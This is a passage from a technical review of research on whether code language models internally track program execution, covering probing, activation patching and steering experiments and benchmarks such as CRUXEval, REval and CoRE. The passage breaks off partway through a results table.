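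This is the more convincing of the two experiments. It shows that the hidden states contain some information about the robot in a form that fits the real rules, even though the training text never showed the intermediate grids. As Rinard acknowledged in MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, the experiments were consistent with the model using that information to write its programs, but were not designed to test whether it does. The obvious next step would be to test this with activation patching.

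### No branches and no loops

The full Karel language has loops and conditionals, but Jin and Rinard removed them, so every program in their experiments runs each command exactly once, in order. The closest thing to a condition is in `move`, which does nothing when the robot faces an obstacle. Nobody could write the counting function in this language. We therefore can't determine from these results whether a model would learn which statements run, which is what changes when `>` replaces `>=`. The follow-up uses the same straight-line programs.

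*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a transformer trained on execution traces of random programs, including programs with branches. The programs were in MicroPy, a small language that can in principle express any computation. The model then ran human-written programs that weren't in its training data and got every token right. Those programs were longer than the training programs and used `if` more heavily, so the model had learned more than the typical mix of operations. But its training text spelled out every step of each run, whereas Jin and Rinard's model had to infer the steps from the first and last grids. Learning control flow by inference is harder, and it seems nobody has yet run the Karel experiment with `if` and `while` restored.

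### Following a value from name to name

Variables are another part of ordinary code that the robot experiment lacks. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a model on programs like this one:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line asks for the value of `z`. To answer 8, the model has to trace `z` to `q`, `q` to `b`, and `b` to the number, and ignore `k`. The real programs have 16 assignments before the question, and the chain from the question to the number has one to four links. The other lines form other chains, some of which branch off from the right one. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 such programs. Its accuracy on new programs was more than 99.9 percent.

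Training again had three phases. At first the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12 percent of the time. Then accuracy jumped to 56 percent because the model had learned a shortcut: it usually gave the number on the first line, or sometimes the one on the second. This often works because long chains take up many lines and so tend to start near the top. On programs whose answer was on the first line, accuracy passed 90 percent. Much later in training, overall accuracy jumped to 99 percent, and the model did well wherever the answer was. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same phases.

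Wu and colleagues tested what the hidden states do, which the Karel study did not. They ran two versions of a program that differ only in the number at the end of the relevant chain (8 and 5, say), then copied hidden states from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. By seeing which copied states changed the model's answer to the new number, they traced the number through the network. It starts at the `8`, passes to the `b` in `q = b`, then to the `q` in `z = q`, and on to the `z` in the question. Most of this happens in layers 6 to 10. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, copy the number, and one head handles both the second and third links.

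They also found that variable names and numbers occupy separate parts of the hidden state. Swapping only the 10 directions that best predicted the number had the intended effect 92 percent of the time, and swapping only the 26 directions for the variable's name worked 87 percent of the time. These results are much stronger evidence than a successful probe.

The finished model still uses the shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, the number mostly goes straight to the end of the program in the first layers, without passing along the chain. The proper mechanism takes over only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. Although the model had 99.9 percent accuracy on its test set, the shortcut failed on programs of unfamiliar length. Accuracy stayed high for programs of 2 to 25 lines if the answer was on the second line or later, but if it was on the first line, accuracy dropped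 sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

The model also handled chains of up to 13 links when the answer was not on the first two lines. This result is harder to interpret. With 12 layers, the model can't follow 13 links at one per layer, so it must be doing something the patching tests on shorter chains didn't reveal. And if the programs still had 16 assignments, a chain of 13 would leave only three other lines, and so few wrong numbers to choose from.

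Wu and colleagues also expected to find the complete program state in the hidden states, but didn't. They used linear probes to try to read the values of all variables at the end of each line. Probes on the best layer recovered 31 percent of the assigned values, and the whole state only 9 percent of the time. They conclude that the model tracks only the variables it needs. That can't be quite right, because in this kind of network nothing computed at an earlier line can depend on the question at the end. More likely, each value is stored at its own line and no single vector contains them all. The model can answer the question without the complete list of values that an interpreter keeps.

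### Does code teach models to track things in text?

If training on code teaches a model to keep track of variables, it might also help it keep track of objects described in ordinary English. Kim and Schuster had earlier found that GPT-3.5 could follow objects between boxes while GPT-3 could not, and they suspected that code in the training data made the difference. OpenAI had published little about either model's data, so in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested the idea on pairs of open models, each made up of a general model and the same model after further training on code.

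The test describes seven boxes and their contents, followed by up to 12 operations such as "Remove the car from Box 0" or "Move the map from Box 6 to Box 2". The model then has to list what each box contains. Kim and colleagues separately scored the boxes that no operation had changed, because a model can get those right by copying the first sentence. The original Llama model with 7 billion parameters, for example, was right on 98 percent of the unchanged boxes and 4 percent of the others.

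Extra code training clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. It helped the smallest Llama 2 and Google's Gemma only a little, and on boxes with several changes these two did no better than a baseline that picked random objects mentioned with the box. Further training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit. The amount of code may matter, since DeepSeek's coding model was trained on 2 trillion additional tokens and the Llama ones on 500 billion. But comparing these pairs can't separate the effect of code from that of more training in general, because none of them includes the same base model trained on another 500 billion tokens of ordinary prose.

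More recent work makes code look less necessary. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, replaced the boxes with short, readable stories in which people carry objects from place to place. When given options, the 48 people they tested chose the right final location 79 percent of the time. A model from the open Pythia family reached human level with only 410 million parameters, and the 12-billion-parameter version scored 90 percent. Invented words and implausible objects made little difference, so the models weren't just guessing where such things usually go.

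The two results are compatible, because the story task is easier. The model only has to assign a higher probability to the correct final location of one object than to a wrong one, while in the box task it has to produce the full contents of every box. Pythia's training text includes some code from GitHub, so these results don't show what a model would learn without any code. But they suggest that a model can learn to follow a few objects through a story without the huge amounts of extra code used in the earlier comparison.

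Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined how CodeLlama-13B, one of the models that had clearly benefited from training on code, works out what is in the boxes. If the model updated the boxes one operation at a time, its hidden state at the end of the text should show where every object is. Probes for these locations got less than 30 percent right on the objects mentioned in the text, where chance is about 12 percent. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question got nearly 90 percent right, where chance is 50 percent. Tang and colleagues also could not find that box's earlier contents in earlier layers, where they would appear if the model worked through the operations layer by layer. The model seems to wait until the question names a box and then collect everything relevant at once.

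When someone in the text removes an object, the model attaches a kind of tag that makes the object's name less likely in the answer, whichever box the question is about. This usually works, since an object that has left one box is often in none of the others. But if a text mentions two watches and someone removes only one, a tag on the word "watch" would make the model less likely to name either. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of error from this mechanism and confirmed them in the model's answers. The tag is a poor imitation of deletion in a programming language, where deleting an entry from one list doesn't change any other list. Code training improved the model's answers without giving it anything like an interpreter.

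Larger models have these difficulties too. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that pretrained models performed at chance on its most general class of finite-state tasks, at every sequence length. Their scores also depended strongly on how the sequences were written out. Frontier reasoning models did better but still struggled with long sequences in the harder kinds of task.

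### From toy models to large ones

The robot and variable experiments refute the general claim that a network trained only to predict tokens can never learn anything beyond surface statistics, because one clear counterexample is enough, however small the model. The experiments are much less informative about what a particular large model has learned from GitHub.

Researchers design toy data to defeat shortcuts. Wu and colleagues say that in early experiments, when the programs had fewer or shorter distracting chains, their models solved the task without learning to follow variables. They had to adjust how they sampled programs until the shortcuts no longer worked. Nobody does this for real code, which is full of helpful names and familiar loops. Training on real code may therefore put less pressure on a large model to learn the general rule, at least for ordinary programs. But its training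 data is also far more varied, and includes tests and bug reports in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. I don't expect the toy experiments to settle which effect is larger.

The mechanisms may differ too. Tang and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on toy models, which did learn to combine a series of rearrangements across their layers. They suspect that the explicit names in the box task explain the difference. After reading "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model can look up the word "jar" later without updating anything. A model could do the same with programs full of descriptive names.

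Some evidence suggests that larger models learn in the same phases as small ones. Chan and Huang (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models with 163 million parameters on a mixture of natural text and made-up comparison questions, such as which of two countries is larger. The models went through phases of favouring frequent names or the name mentioned last, and only later chose the correct one. When Chan and Huang made all names equally frequent, the preference for common names weakened and the models learned the task faster. They then found the same three phases in OLMo-2 32B, a model about 200 times larger. They could study its phases because its developers publish the training data and intermediate versions of the model, which the companies behind the leading coding models generally don't.

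## Measurements inside large pretrained models

Anyone can read and alter the hidden states of a model whose weights are public, so researchers have applied the methods of the toy experiments to larger models. They want to know whether a hidden state contains a given fact about a program, whether the model uses that fact to produce its output, and whether it does so correctly. Most of this work uses small or medium-sized open models, since outsiders can't inspect the strongest commercial ones.

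### Filling in a missing operator

Early results were mixed. In 2022, Troshin and Chirkova's probes recovered little about whether two programs are equivalent. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, reached a more favourable conclusion, mostly without probes. They used CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two models that learn by filling in hidden tokens, and hid the comparison operator in Java conditions. Then they rewrote each program so that it did the same thing but needed a different operator:

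```java
if (a == b) { return true; } else { return false; }
if (a != b) { return false; } else { return true; }
```

A model that simply favours the most common operator would write `==` in both lines. GraphCodeBERT filled in 88 percent of the original operators correctly and 68 percent of the rewritten ones, and got both versions right in 65 percent of 1,425 cases. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on ordinary language, got both right in only 2 percent. Memorised conditions don't explain the difference. In the 55 percent of cases where neither version of the condition appeared in the training code, GraphCodeBERT still got both right about half the time.

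The models did worst on the boundary case, where the two compared values are equal. Swapping the branches of `if (i < n)` requires changing the operator to `>=`, but they often chose `>`. Ahmed and colleagues suspect this is because `<=` and `>=` were rare, appearing only about 25 times each in the original conditions. A model can also succeed at the task without tracing the code's execution, by working out which comparison a programmer would probably have written given what the two branches do.

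They also compared hidden states for whole programs. A program's state was 16 to 28 percent closer to that of an equivalent rewrite than to that of a version with swapped branches and an unchanged operator, even though the latter shares more text with the original. The models may be sensitive to meaning, or they may have reacted to the oddness of the latter version, since a program with its branches the wrong way round is usually nonsense.

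### What each variable is for

Modern models read from left to right and are many times larger. In October 2026, Vasson and colleagues tested whether five such models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, represent what each variable in a program is for. They used eleven roles that Jorma Sajaniemi had defined to describe how people understand programs. A "gatherer" accumulates values, as `total` does in `total = total + price`. A "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far, a "stepper" moves through a predictable sequence, and a "one-way flag" changes at most once. In the counting function, `limit` is a "fixed value", and `x` is a "walker" because it visits the items of a list.

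A variable's role often depends on more than one line of code. In `n = n + k`, `n` is a stepper if `k` is a fixed number and a gatherer if `k` comes from the data. A model therefore has to combine information from several lines to predict roles reliably.

The researchers wrote a program that assigns roles automatically and ran it on 126,926 files in five languages. It found at least one role for about 1.7 million variables. They had a person label 660 variables without seeing the program's labels. The person agreed with 86 percent of the roles the program assigned, but the program missed about a third of the roles the person found. Some of the probes' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

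Vasson and colleagues tested the probes on 4,238 pairs of similar variables, in which one variable had a given role and the other didn't. At the first `total` in `total = total + price`, a model hasn't yet processed the rest of the line, so they added a harmless line such as `print(total)` after the statement and read the hidden state at the `total` in the new line.

The probes reached an average precision of 0.90, where uninformative scores would give 0.50. The researchers compared them with two simple classifiers that had no access to the model, one using the characters of the variable's name and the other using the characters of the code up to the point where the probe read the state. The probes beat both for every role and every model, though sometimes narrowly. For variables that hold the best value so far, the code classifier scored 0.90 and the probes 0.95. Giving the variable a neutral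 name barely lowered the probes' scores, so they weren't relying only on names like `total` or `best`. But the test left all other names and the comments in place.

### Ranked correctly, labelled wrongly

These pairs compare different variables, often from different programs. For a stricter test, Vasson and colleagues edited the code so that a variable lost its role. In one example, a loop adds up running times with `total += result`, which the edit changes to `total = result`. The variable now holds only the latest time, although its name, the loop and the final line `return total / runs` still suggest a sum. They collected 1,698 such edits and had language models check them without running the code.

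The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81 to 88 percent of pairs, but they still assigned the old role to 68 to 71 percent of the edited variables. For example, a probe might score the original 0.9 and the edited version 0.8. If the cut-off for a gatherer is 0.5, the probe ranks the two correctly but labels both as gatherers.

The probes labelled nearly everything in this test as having the role, and the published figures imply that they labelled at least 90 percent of the originals that way too. The hidden state seems to change when the update changes, but the surrounding code seems to affect the score more. Someone using such a probe to find bugs would miss most of these edits, and `total = result` is the kind of mistake programmers make.

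Even the ranking task can be done partly from the text, because an edit changes the text as well as the behaviour. The classifier that saw only the characters of the code ranked 75 percent of the pairs correctly, and the hidden states added only 6 to 13 percentage points to that.

The probe may also be partly responsible for the wrong labels. Vasson and colleagues trained it and set its cut-off on pairs of different variables, not on nearly identical programs. A probe trained on small edits might separate them much better. More generally, when a probe fails, the information may still be in the model, either elsewhere or in a form the probe can't read. For instance, at the variable's original position, before the model had seen the rest of the line, the probes ranked the edits little better than chance. A successful probe may also have computed part of the answer itself instead of reading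 it from the model. Vasson and colleagues checked for this only with their text classifiers and had no control like Jin and Rinard's altered languages.

The researchers also asked twelve models directly whether a variable had a given role, giving them the role's definition and up to eight worked examples. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, answered 72 percent of the questions correctly, where guessing would score 50 percent. On a different set of variables, the probes averaged 83 percent with smaller models. Models may therefore contain information about roles that they can't easily put into an answer. But these were base models, which haven't been trained to answer questions, so the question format may have lowered their scores.

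### Probing agents while they work

Probes also recover information from models working on real software. In July 2026, *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* reported probing two open models across 22,714 agent runs on 1,231 tasks. After each edit, the researchers checked whether the program parsed, whether it passed all the tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether the agent had broken a test that used to pass. They trained probes to predict these facts from the models' hidden states.

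They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random moment when the program has the property than to one when it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The best AUC for passing all the tests was 0.83. Probes trained on shuffled labels fell to 0.5. Probes trained on one benchmark and tested on the other had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.78 for the two measures of correctness. The signal was usually strongest in the middle layers.

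It is hard to tell from this how well the models understand the code. An agent's context includes the output of tests it has run and its own remarks about them. If it has just read that three tests failed, its hidden state can reflect that without any analysis of the program. The shuffled labels rule out the possibility that the probe only fits noise, but a simple classifier that reads the agent's log might do just as well.

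The researchers also trained probes to predict the program's future state, and these did better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. For one of the models, the AUC for passing all the tests fell over that range from about 0.77 to 0.55 on one benchmark and from 0.82 to 0.65 on the other. They call this the agent's "programming horizon" and interpret it as a sign that the model anticipates edits it hasn't made yet. A simpler explanation is that each label stays the same until the next edit. The median run had two edits in 52 steps, so the program 25 steps ahead is often the current program. The look-ahead results for the Karel robot had the same problem. A probe could also detect that a task is easy, which would help it predict success at any distance. On one benchmark the AUC was still about 0.60 after 50 steps, which fits that explanation better than detailed planning.

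The paper includes the caveat that "Decodability is not causality" and leaves it to future work to test whether changing the hidden states changes the edits.

### Steering a model towards a role

Vasson and colleagues ran that kind of test for variable roles. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break a hidden state down into many directions, called features, with only a few active at a time. They picked features associated with particular roles, then steered the model while it wrote solutions to short Python exercises. Steering meant either adding the feature to the model's hidden states or changing the network so that it could no longer add anything to them in that direction. If the model uses a feature to determine what a variable does, steering should change the variable's role and leave the rest of the program sensible.

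Removing features often made the role disappear, but usually left a program that didn't work. The table counts feature-exercise pairs in which the model's own solution had the role before the removal.

| Model | Cases | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and new program passed | Old program had passed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91 | 41 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 109 | 72 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 187 | 131 | 15 | 13 |

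Some exercises are hard to solve without, say, an accumulator, so few successes would be expected here. But removing the chosen features succeeded only 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more often than removing random ones, a difference within statistical noise. For Gemma 2 2B, removing the gatherer feature lowered the share of correct programs by 33 percentage points, so a role can disappear simply because the model has started writing bad code.

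Adding features had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, it produced the intended role in only 10 to 19 percent of the cases where a reference solution had the role and the model's own solution didn't. In one of the more striking successes, a function that just returned 0 became a working search for the most frequent item. In one of the failures, a correct program checked whether a piece of text occurred inside each string in a list. After steering, it compared the text with `i` using `==` and failed two of its three tests.

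In a smaller experiment, Vasson and colleagues used practice exercises to choose the steering strength, accepting only strengths that barely reduced the number of correct programs. The best strength was zero in ten of the eleven combinations of model and role.

These results are a good reason not to assume that a successful probe gives a way to control the model's behavior. The models may still use variable roles. They could spread a role over many features, or use it in a way that adding one direction can't imitate.

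### When an answer becomes usable

Chen and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish information that is present from information that the model can use. They generated 24,300 short Python programs with single-digit answers. Each program ends with a comment such as `# The value of result is "`, so the next token should be the answer. After every layer, they tested the last token's hidden state in two ways.

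The answer has reached *availability* if a linear probe can recover it from that state. To find out whether the model itself can use the state, they ran the model again on the closing comment alone, without the program. At the same layer, they replaced the last token's state with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish. Without the program, those layers had to get the answer from the copied state. The bare comment makes the model favour the digit 1, so the researchers subtracted that preference. The answer has reached *readiness* if the probe and the remaining layers both give it correctly at the same layer. For a program with the correct answer t:

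A = the first layer where the probe gives t

R = the first layer where the probe and the remaining layers both give t

gap = R − A

In the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the gap averaged 10.7 of 28 layers. Across the 16 models tested, the average gap ranged from 24 to 42 percent of a model's depth.

The definition makes the gap look more consistent than it is. Readiness requires the probe to be correct too, so the gap can never be negative, even though the remaining layers were correct before the probe was in about a quarter of cases. A probe that is correct by chance in an early layer also counts as availability, but the average gap was still around ten layers when Chen and colleagues required three correct layers in a row.

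Copying only the last token's state can also miss a value that the model has stored elsewhere. A model may keep a value at the line where the program sets it and retrieve it late, as Wu and colleagues' small model did. It could then answer correctly even though its last token did not appear ready. This probably happens in some runs, because 18 percent of the 8,255 runs that never reached readiness ended with the right answer, compared with the 10 percent expected from random guessing among ten digits.

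### How runs go wrong

Chen and colleagues sort the runs in which the answer becomes available into four outcomes. Runs that reach readiness are "resolved" if the final answer is right and "overprocessed" if it is wrong. Runs that never reach readiness are "misresolved" if they settle on one wrong digit in the last quarter of the layers and "unresolved" if they have no clear favourite. The table shows the percentages for the main model.

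| Type of program | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along unchanged | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| Conditionals | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
| Loops | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| The same loops, unrolled | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |

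The most surprising runs are the overprocessed ones, in which the model at some layer had a state from which its own later layers could produce the right answer, yet it ended up with a wrong one. This happened in more than a third of the arithmetic programs. When Chen and colleagues blended the earlier state back in shortly afterwards, they corrected 48 percent of a sample of overprocessed runs, averaged over the six types. But in arithmetic programs, the same treatment left only 60 percent of the previously correct answers correct, so some of the corrections may be partly due to luck.

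For unresolved runs, the researchers took the state from the layer where the answer first became available and blended it in near the end of the network. This corrected 22 to 38 percent of the runs, depending on the type of program, and 84 to 100 percent of previously correct answers stayed correct. In the corrected runs, the model had information that could have produced the right answer but failed to use it. Most unresolved runs stayed wrong, so moving the information closer to the output is usually not enough.

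"Readiness" is also a strong word for what the researchers measured. They copied states into a slightly different comment and let the model choose any token, not just a digit. States from the readiness layer gave the right answer 20 to 44 percent of the time, clearly more often than states from before it (3 to 18 percent), but most of the transfers still failed.

### Conditionals, function calls and loops

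The main model reached readiness in 82 percent of the runs with conditionals. Most of the failures came afterwards, when later layers lost the answer. Blending the earlier state back in corrected 52 percent of the overprocessed conditionals tested and left 92 percent of the previously correct ones intact.

But the conditionals were easier in one respect, because the possible answers can appear in the code. In one published example, a function returns 7 if `x >= 42` and 3 otherwise, and the code calls it with 55. The model only has to choose between those two digits, and changing `>=` to `>` would make no difference at 55. The results for conditionals are therefore weak evidence of whether the model handles exact boundaries. In conditional runs that never reached readiness, the answer digit appeared in the code more often when the model was right than when it was wrong, which suggests that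 it sometimes just picked a digit from the code.

Function calls caused a different kind of failure. The share of resolved runs fell from 61 percent with one call to 2.5 percent with three nested calls, while the share of unresolved runs rose from 19 to 57 percent. As nesting increased, the probe still found the answer at about the same depth, but the remaining layers could use it less often. With longer arithmetic, by contrast, the model more often reached readiness and then lost the answer. Accuracy alone would show the same steep decline in both cases.

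The comparison of loops with unrolled loops is the best-controlled part of the study, because both versions make the same updates and return the same answer. One loop repeats `a, b = b, a + 1` four times, and its unrolled version writes that line out four times. Other researchers had already found that unrolling loops makes models less accurate. In this study, availability came at about the same depth in both forms, but 67 percent of the loops reached readiness, compared with 55 percent of the unrolled versions.

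One possible reason straight-line code is harder than a loop is that the loop gives the number of repetitions explicitly. Two rounds of `a, b = b, a + 1` add 1 to each variable, so someone who knows the pattern can see that four rounds add 2 to `a`. In the unrolled version, they have to count the lines first. The study didn't test this explanation.

Chen and colleagues traced part of the difference to particular components, using 107 matched pairs of programs that update two variables. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The researchers copied the feed-forward outputs of two late layers from the loop run into the matching unrolled run. This closed 83 percent of the gap between the two runs' scores for the correct answer, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying from an unrelated program closed 30 percent of the gap and corrected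 none. These components clearly contribute to the model's advantage on loops, but raising the correct answer's score is often not enough to make it the model's top choice. The exact components probably differ between models, as they did when the researchers traced where overprocessed runs go wrong.

### Choosing between `break` and `continue`

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation* describes a search for the parts of Gemma-2 2B that predict the Python keywords `break`, which ends a loop, and `continue`, which skips to the loop's next iteration. Both appear inside loops, usually after a condition. The researchers estimated which attention heads most directly affect the scores of these keywords, then copied the outputs of the top five heads from a normal run into a run with an altered prompt.

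For `break`, this restored 25.4 percent of the model's lost preference for the right keyword, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15.3 to 34.1. For `continue`, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. These heads help the model predict `break`, but about three quarters of the effect comes from elsewhere. The model may still have a mechanism for `continue`, because a search that ranks heads by their direct effect could easily miss heads that act indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Even a complete account of either keyword would explain how the model writes it, not how it tracks what the keyword does when the code runs.

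### When the comment contradicts the code

A model can also use information that is present and causally important but wrong. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 sets of three short Python functions. In each set, the first function has names and comments that match its code. The second has a misleading name or comment, such as "odd" where the function checks for even numbers. The third keeps the original wording but has different code, such as a `1` in place of a `0` in the check. The researchers asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters what each function returns.

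Accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points when the words and the code disagreed. The functions with altered words are the more informative half, because their code, and so the right answer, hadn't changed. CodeLlama's accuracy on them still fell from 89 to 44 percent, and Llama 3.1's from 84 to 64 percent. Many of the wrong answers were the ones the misleading words suggested, so the errors weren't just random.

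The size of the drop doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary code. Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only examples in which the conflict affected at least one of the four models, which inflates the average. The models are also several generations old.

To find where the conflict affects the model, they copied hidden states between matching and conflicting versions, one token and one layer at a time. A recovery score of 1 means copying a single state shifted the model's preference between the two possible answers as far as switching to the other version would. The median of the best scores was about 1 at the changed word, around layer 2, and again at the last token, around layers 23 to 26. Both results are expected because copying the changed word's state in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word, and copying the last token's state in a late layer is almost the same as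 copying the answer.

The middle layers are more informative. Usually only a few tokens in these layers had a substantial effect, with a median of one per run. The best score was typically about 0.5, around layers 10 and 11. In one example, the misleading word was "odd", and the conflict showed up at the `0` in the code's check for even numbers. The model had carried information from the words into its hidden state for the code. This makes it less likely that the model works out what the code does separately and weighs the result against the comment only at the end.

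Misleading words also affected the tests that the models wrote. When a function's wording conflicted with its code, the share of assertions that matched the code's behavior fell by 18 to 44 percentage points. It is less clear that the models were wrong in this task. If a function's name refers to even numbers but its code accepts odd ones, the code may well have a bug, and a good test should then check for what the name describes and fail. But up to 15 percent of the assertions used inputs for which both readings give the same result, so running them doesn't reveal the conflict.

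## Predicting outputs and the steps that lead to them

In a task called output prediction, researchers show a model a program and an input and ask what the program returns. They can test even closed commercial models this way. Running the program gives the correct answer, so researchers can score thousands of predictions without a human judge.

### A list that grows during the loop

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, introduced the best-known benchmark for this task. One of their functions, lightly rewritten, is:

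```python
def extend(items):
    size = len(items)
    for i in range(1 - size, 0):
        items.append(items[i])
    return items
```

The input is the list 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, which has five items, so `i` runs from −4 to −1. Python counts negative indices from the end of a list, so `items[-4]` is the fourth item from the end. Each pass copies one item to the end, which makes the list longer and changes which item the next index refers to.

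| i | List before the step | Item copied |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1 | 6 |
| −3 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6 | 3 |
| −2 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3 | 6 |
| −1 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6 | 6 |

The function returns 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6. GPT-4 answered 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1. This error is unusually informative because the answer would be right if every index referred to the original list. GPT-4 apparently accounted for the loop copying items to the end, but not for the list changing in the meantime.

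### From 63 to 99 percent

CRUXEval contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Gu and colleagues had an open model, Code Llama 34B, write 102,000 candidate functions. In each prompt, they named one of 69 built-in Python operations on strings, lists and dictionaries, and asked for a function that uses it, along with five inputs to that function. They ran the code to get the outputs, removed functions that needed difficult arithmetic, outside libraries or long execution, and picked 800 of the rest at random. A good programmer should be able to solve each one in about a minute without taking notes.

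When CRUXEval came out in January 2024, GPT-4 predicted 63 percent of the outputs correctly, or about 82 percent with a chain of thought. Code Llama 34B, which had written the functions, reached 46 percent. Models that were better at writing code were not always better at predicting what it does. Some models trained further on text from OpenAI's models beat Code Llama by more than 20 percentage points on a popular test of code writing, but did no better on CRUXEval.

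Two years later, *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested models on 684 of the CRUXEval functions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both got about 99 percent right, so the benchmark can no longer separate the strongest models.

### Right for the wrong reason

The functions and their outputs have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. When Spiess and colleagues changed the inputs, Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99 percent but GPT-5.2 fell to 80 percent. Memorised answers can't explain Gemini's score, though they may explain part of GPT-5.2's. Training on a function doesn't guarantee that a model can predict its outputs, at least for older models. Gu and colleagues trained Code Llama on nearly 140,000 further examples, half of them using the benchmark's functions with different inputs, and its accuracy still levelled off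 below 70 percent.

Some answers are also easy to guess. One CRUXEval function returns "Half Life" for numbers between 0 and 1,000, except 6174, and "Not found" for everything else. The exception has no effect because 6174 is above 1,000. For the input 6173, GPT-4 consistently gave the wrong answer, "Half Life", even with a chain of thought, while some other models were right. Random guessing between the two outputs would be right half the time, so this is weak evidence that those models understood the condition better.

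Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a model runs the counting function on 3, 5, 7 with the limit 5. If it evaluates `5 >= 5` as false but also starts `count` at 1, it will still output the correct answer, 2.

### Questions about the run

Two projects from 2024 looked for better evidence. *CodeMind* (Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand, 2024) kept output prediction but added tasks that should depend on the same ability. In one, a model that has written a faulty program gets an input with its correct output and must write a working program. In another, it must shorten a program without changing its behaviour. Models often predicted a program's output on a test input correctly but failed to use that test when writing code. However, CodeMind did not score intermediate states.

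Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, introduced REval, a benchmark with four kinds of question about a program's run: whether a given line runs, what value and type a variable has after a line, which line runs next, and what the program outputs. The models of the time averaged 44.4 percent accuracy. A separate score for how consistent a model's answers were with one another averaged only 10.3, and no open model reached 20.

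A model could, for example, correctly name the next line to run after giving the wrong value for the variable that determines it. Inconsistent answers at a branch or at the end of a loop are better evidence of a problem than those elsewhere, because in most code the next line to run is the next line on the page, which a model can name without knowing any values.

### CoRE: one problem, several programs

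Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE*, tested whether models can predict the outputs of different programs that do the same job, and also asked them about the programs' intermediate states. They took problems from two public collections and had seven language models write 7,308 solutions. They kept solutions that passed the tests, contained some branching and had limited token overlap with other solutions to the same problem. After experts reviewed the selection, 255 programs for 60 problems remained, with about eight test inputs each.

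For the intermediate questions, Gao and colleagues recorded execution traces and had five language models look for the steps where a reader would be most likely to go wrong. In one example from their instructions, a program adds up the rows of a table but stops reading a row when it meets −1. The total is 6 when the program starts on the row 10, −1, 5, and the question is what the total is just after the program stops reading that row. The answer is 16, because 10 is added before the program reaches −1. Experts checked the questions and kept 243.

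Gao and colleagues sort these questions into four overlapping kinds:

- **Arithmetic** (77 questions) covers calculations with several operations and computed list positions.
- **Logic** (178) covers compound conditions and nested branches.
- **State** (185) covers variables that change several times during a run.
- **Boundary** (97) covers turning points such as the last pass through a loop.

They then calculate three scores for each problem:

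I = 1 if the model predicts every output of every version correctly, and 0 otherwise

Wₛ = correct answers to the intermediate questions / number of questions

RCS = I × Wₛ

Strict output consistency is the average of I over the problems. The reasoning consistency score (RCS) gives credit for the steps only when all the outputs are right.

Without a written chain of thought, GPT-5 scored 84.62 percent on strict output consistency but only 18.96 percent on the intermediate questions. Gao and colleagues call this gap "superficial execution", meaning that the model reaches the right output by some shortcut without working out the states in between. With a written chain of thought, GPT-5's score on the intermediate questions rose to 64.93 percent, and its RCS rose from 15.93 to 55.75.

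### Does the gap come from shortcuts?

The results for the other models make this reading doubtful. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Outputs, no written steps | Questions, no written steps | Outputs, with steps | Questions, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.62 | 18.96 | 87.91 | 64.93 |
| o3 | 83.52 | 9.73 | 82.42 | 67.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 41.76 | 27.73 | 51.65 | 64.74 |
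| Claude 4.5 | 65.93 | 62.40 | 68.13 | 64.23 |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.09 | 61.90 | 56.04 | 63.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.04 | 67.95 | 64.84 | 64.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.97 | 62.93 | 34.07 | 63.26 |
| Qwen-3 | 5.49 | 9.38 | 12.09 | 18.90 |

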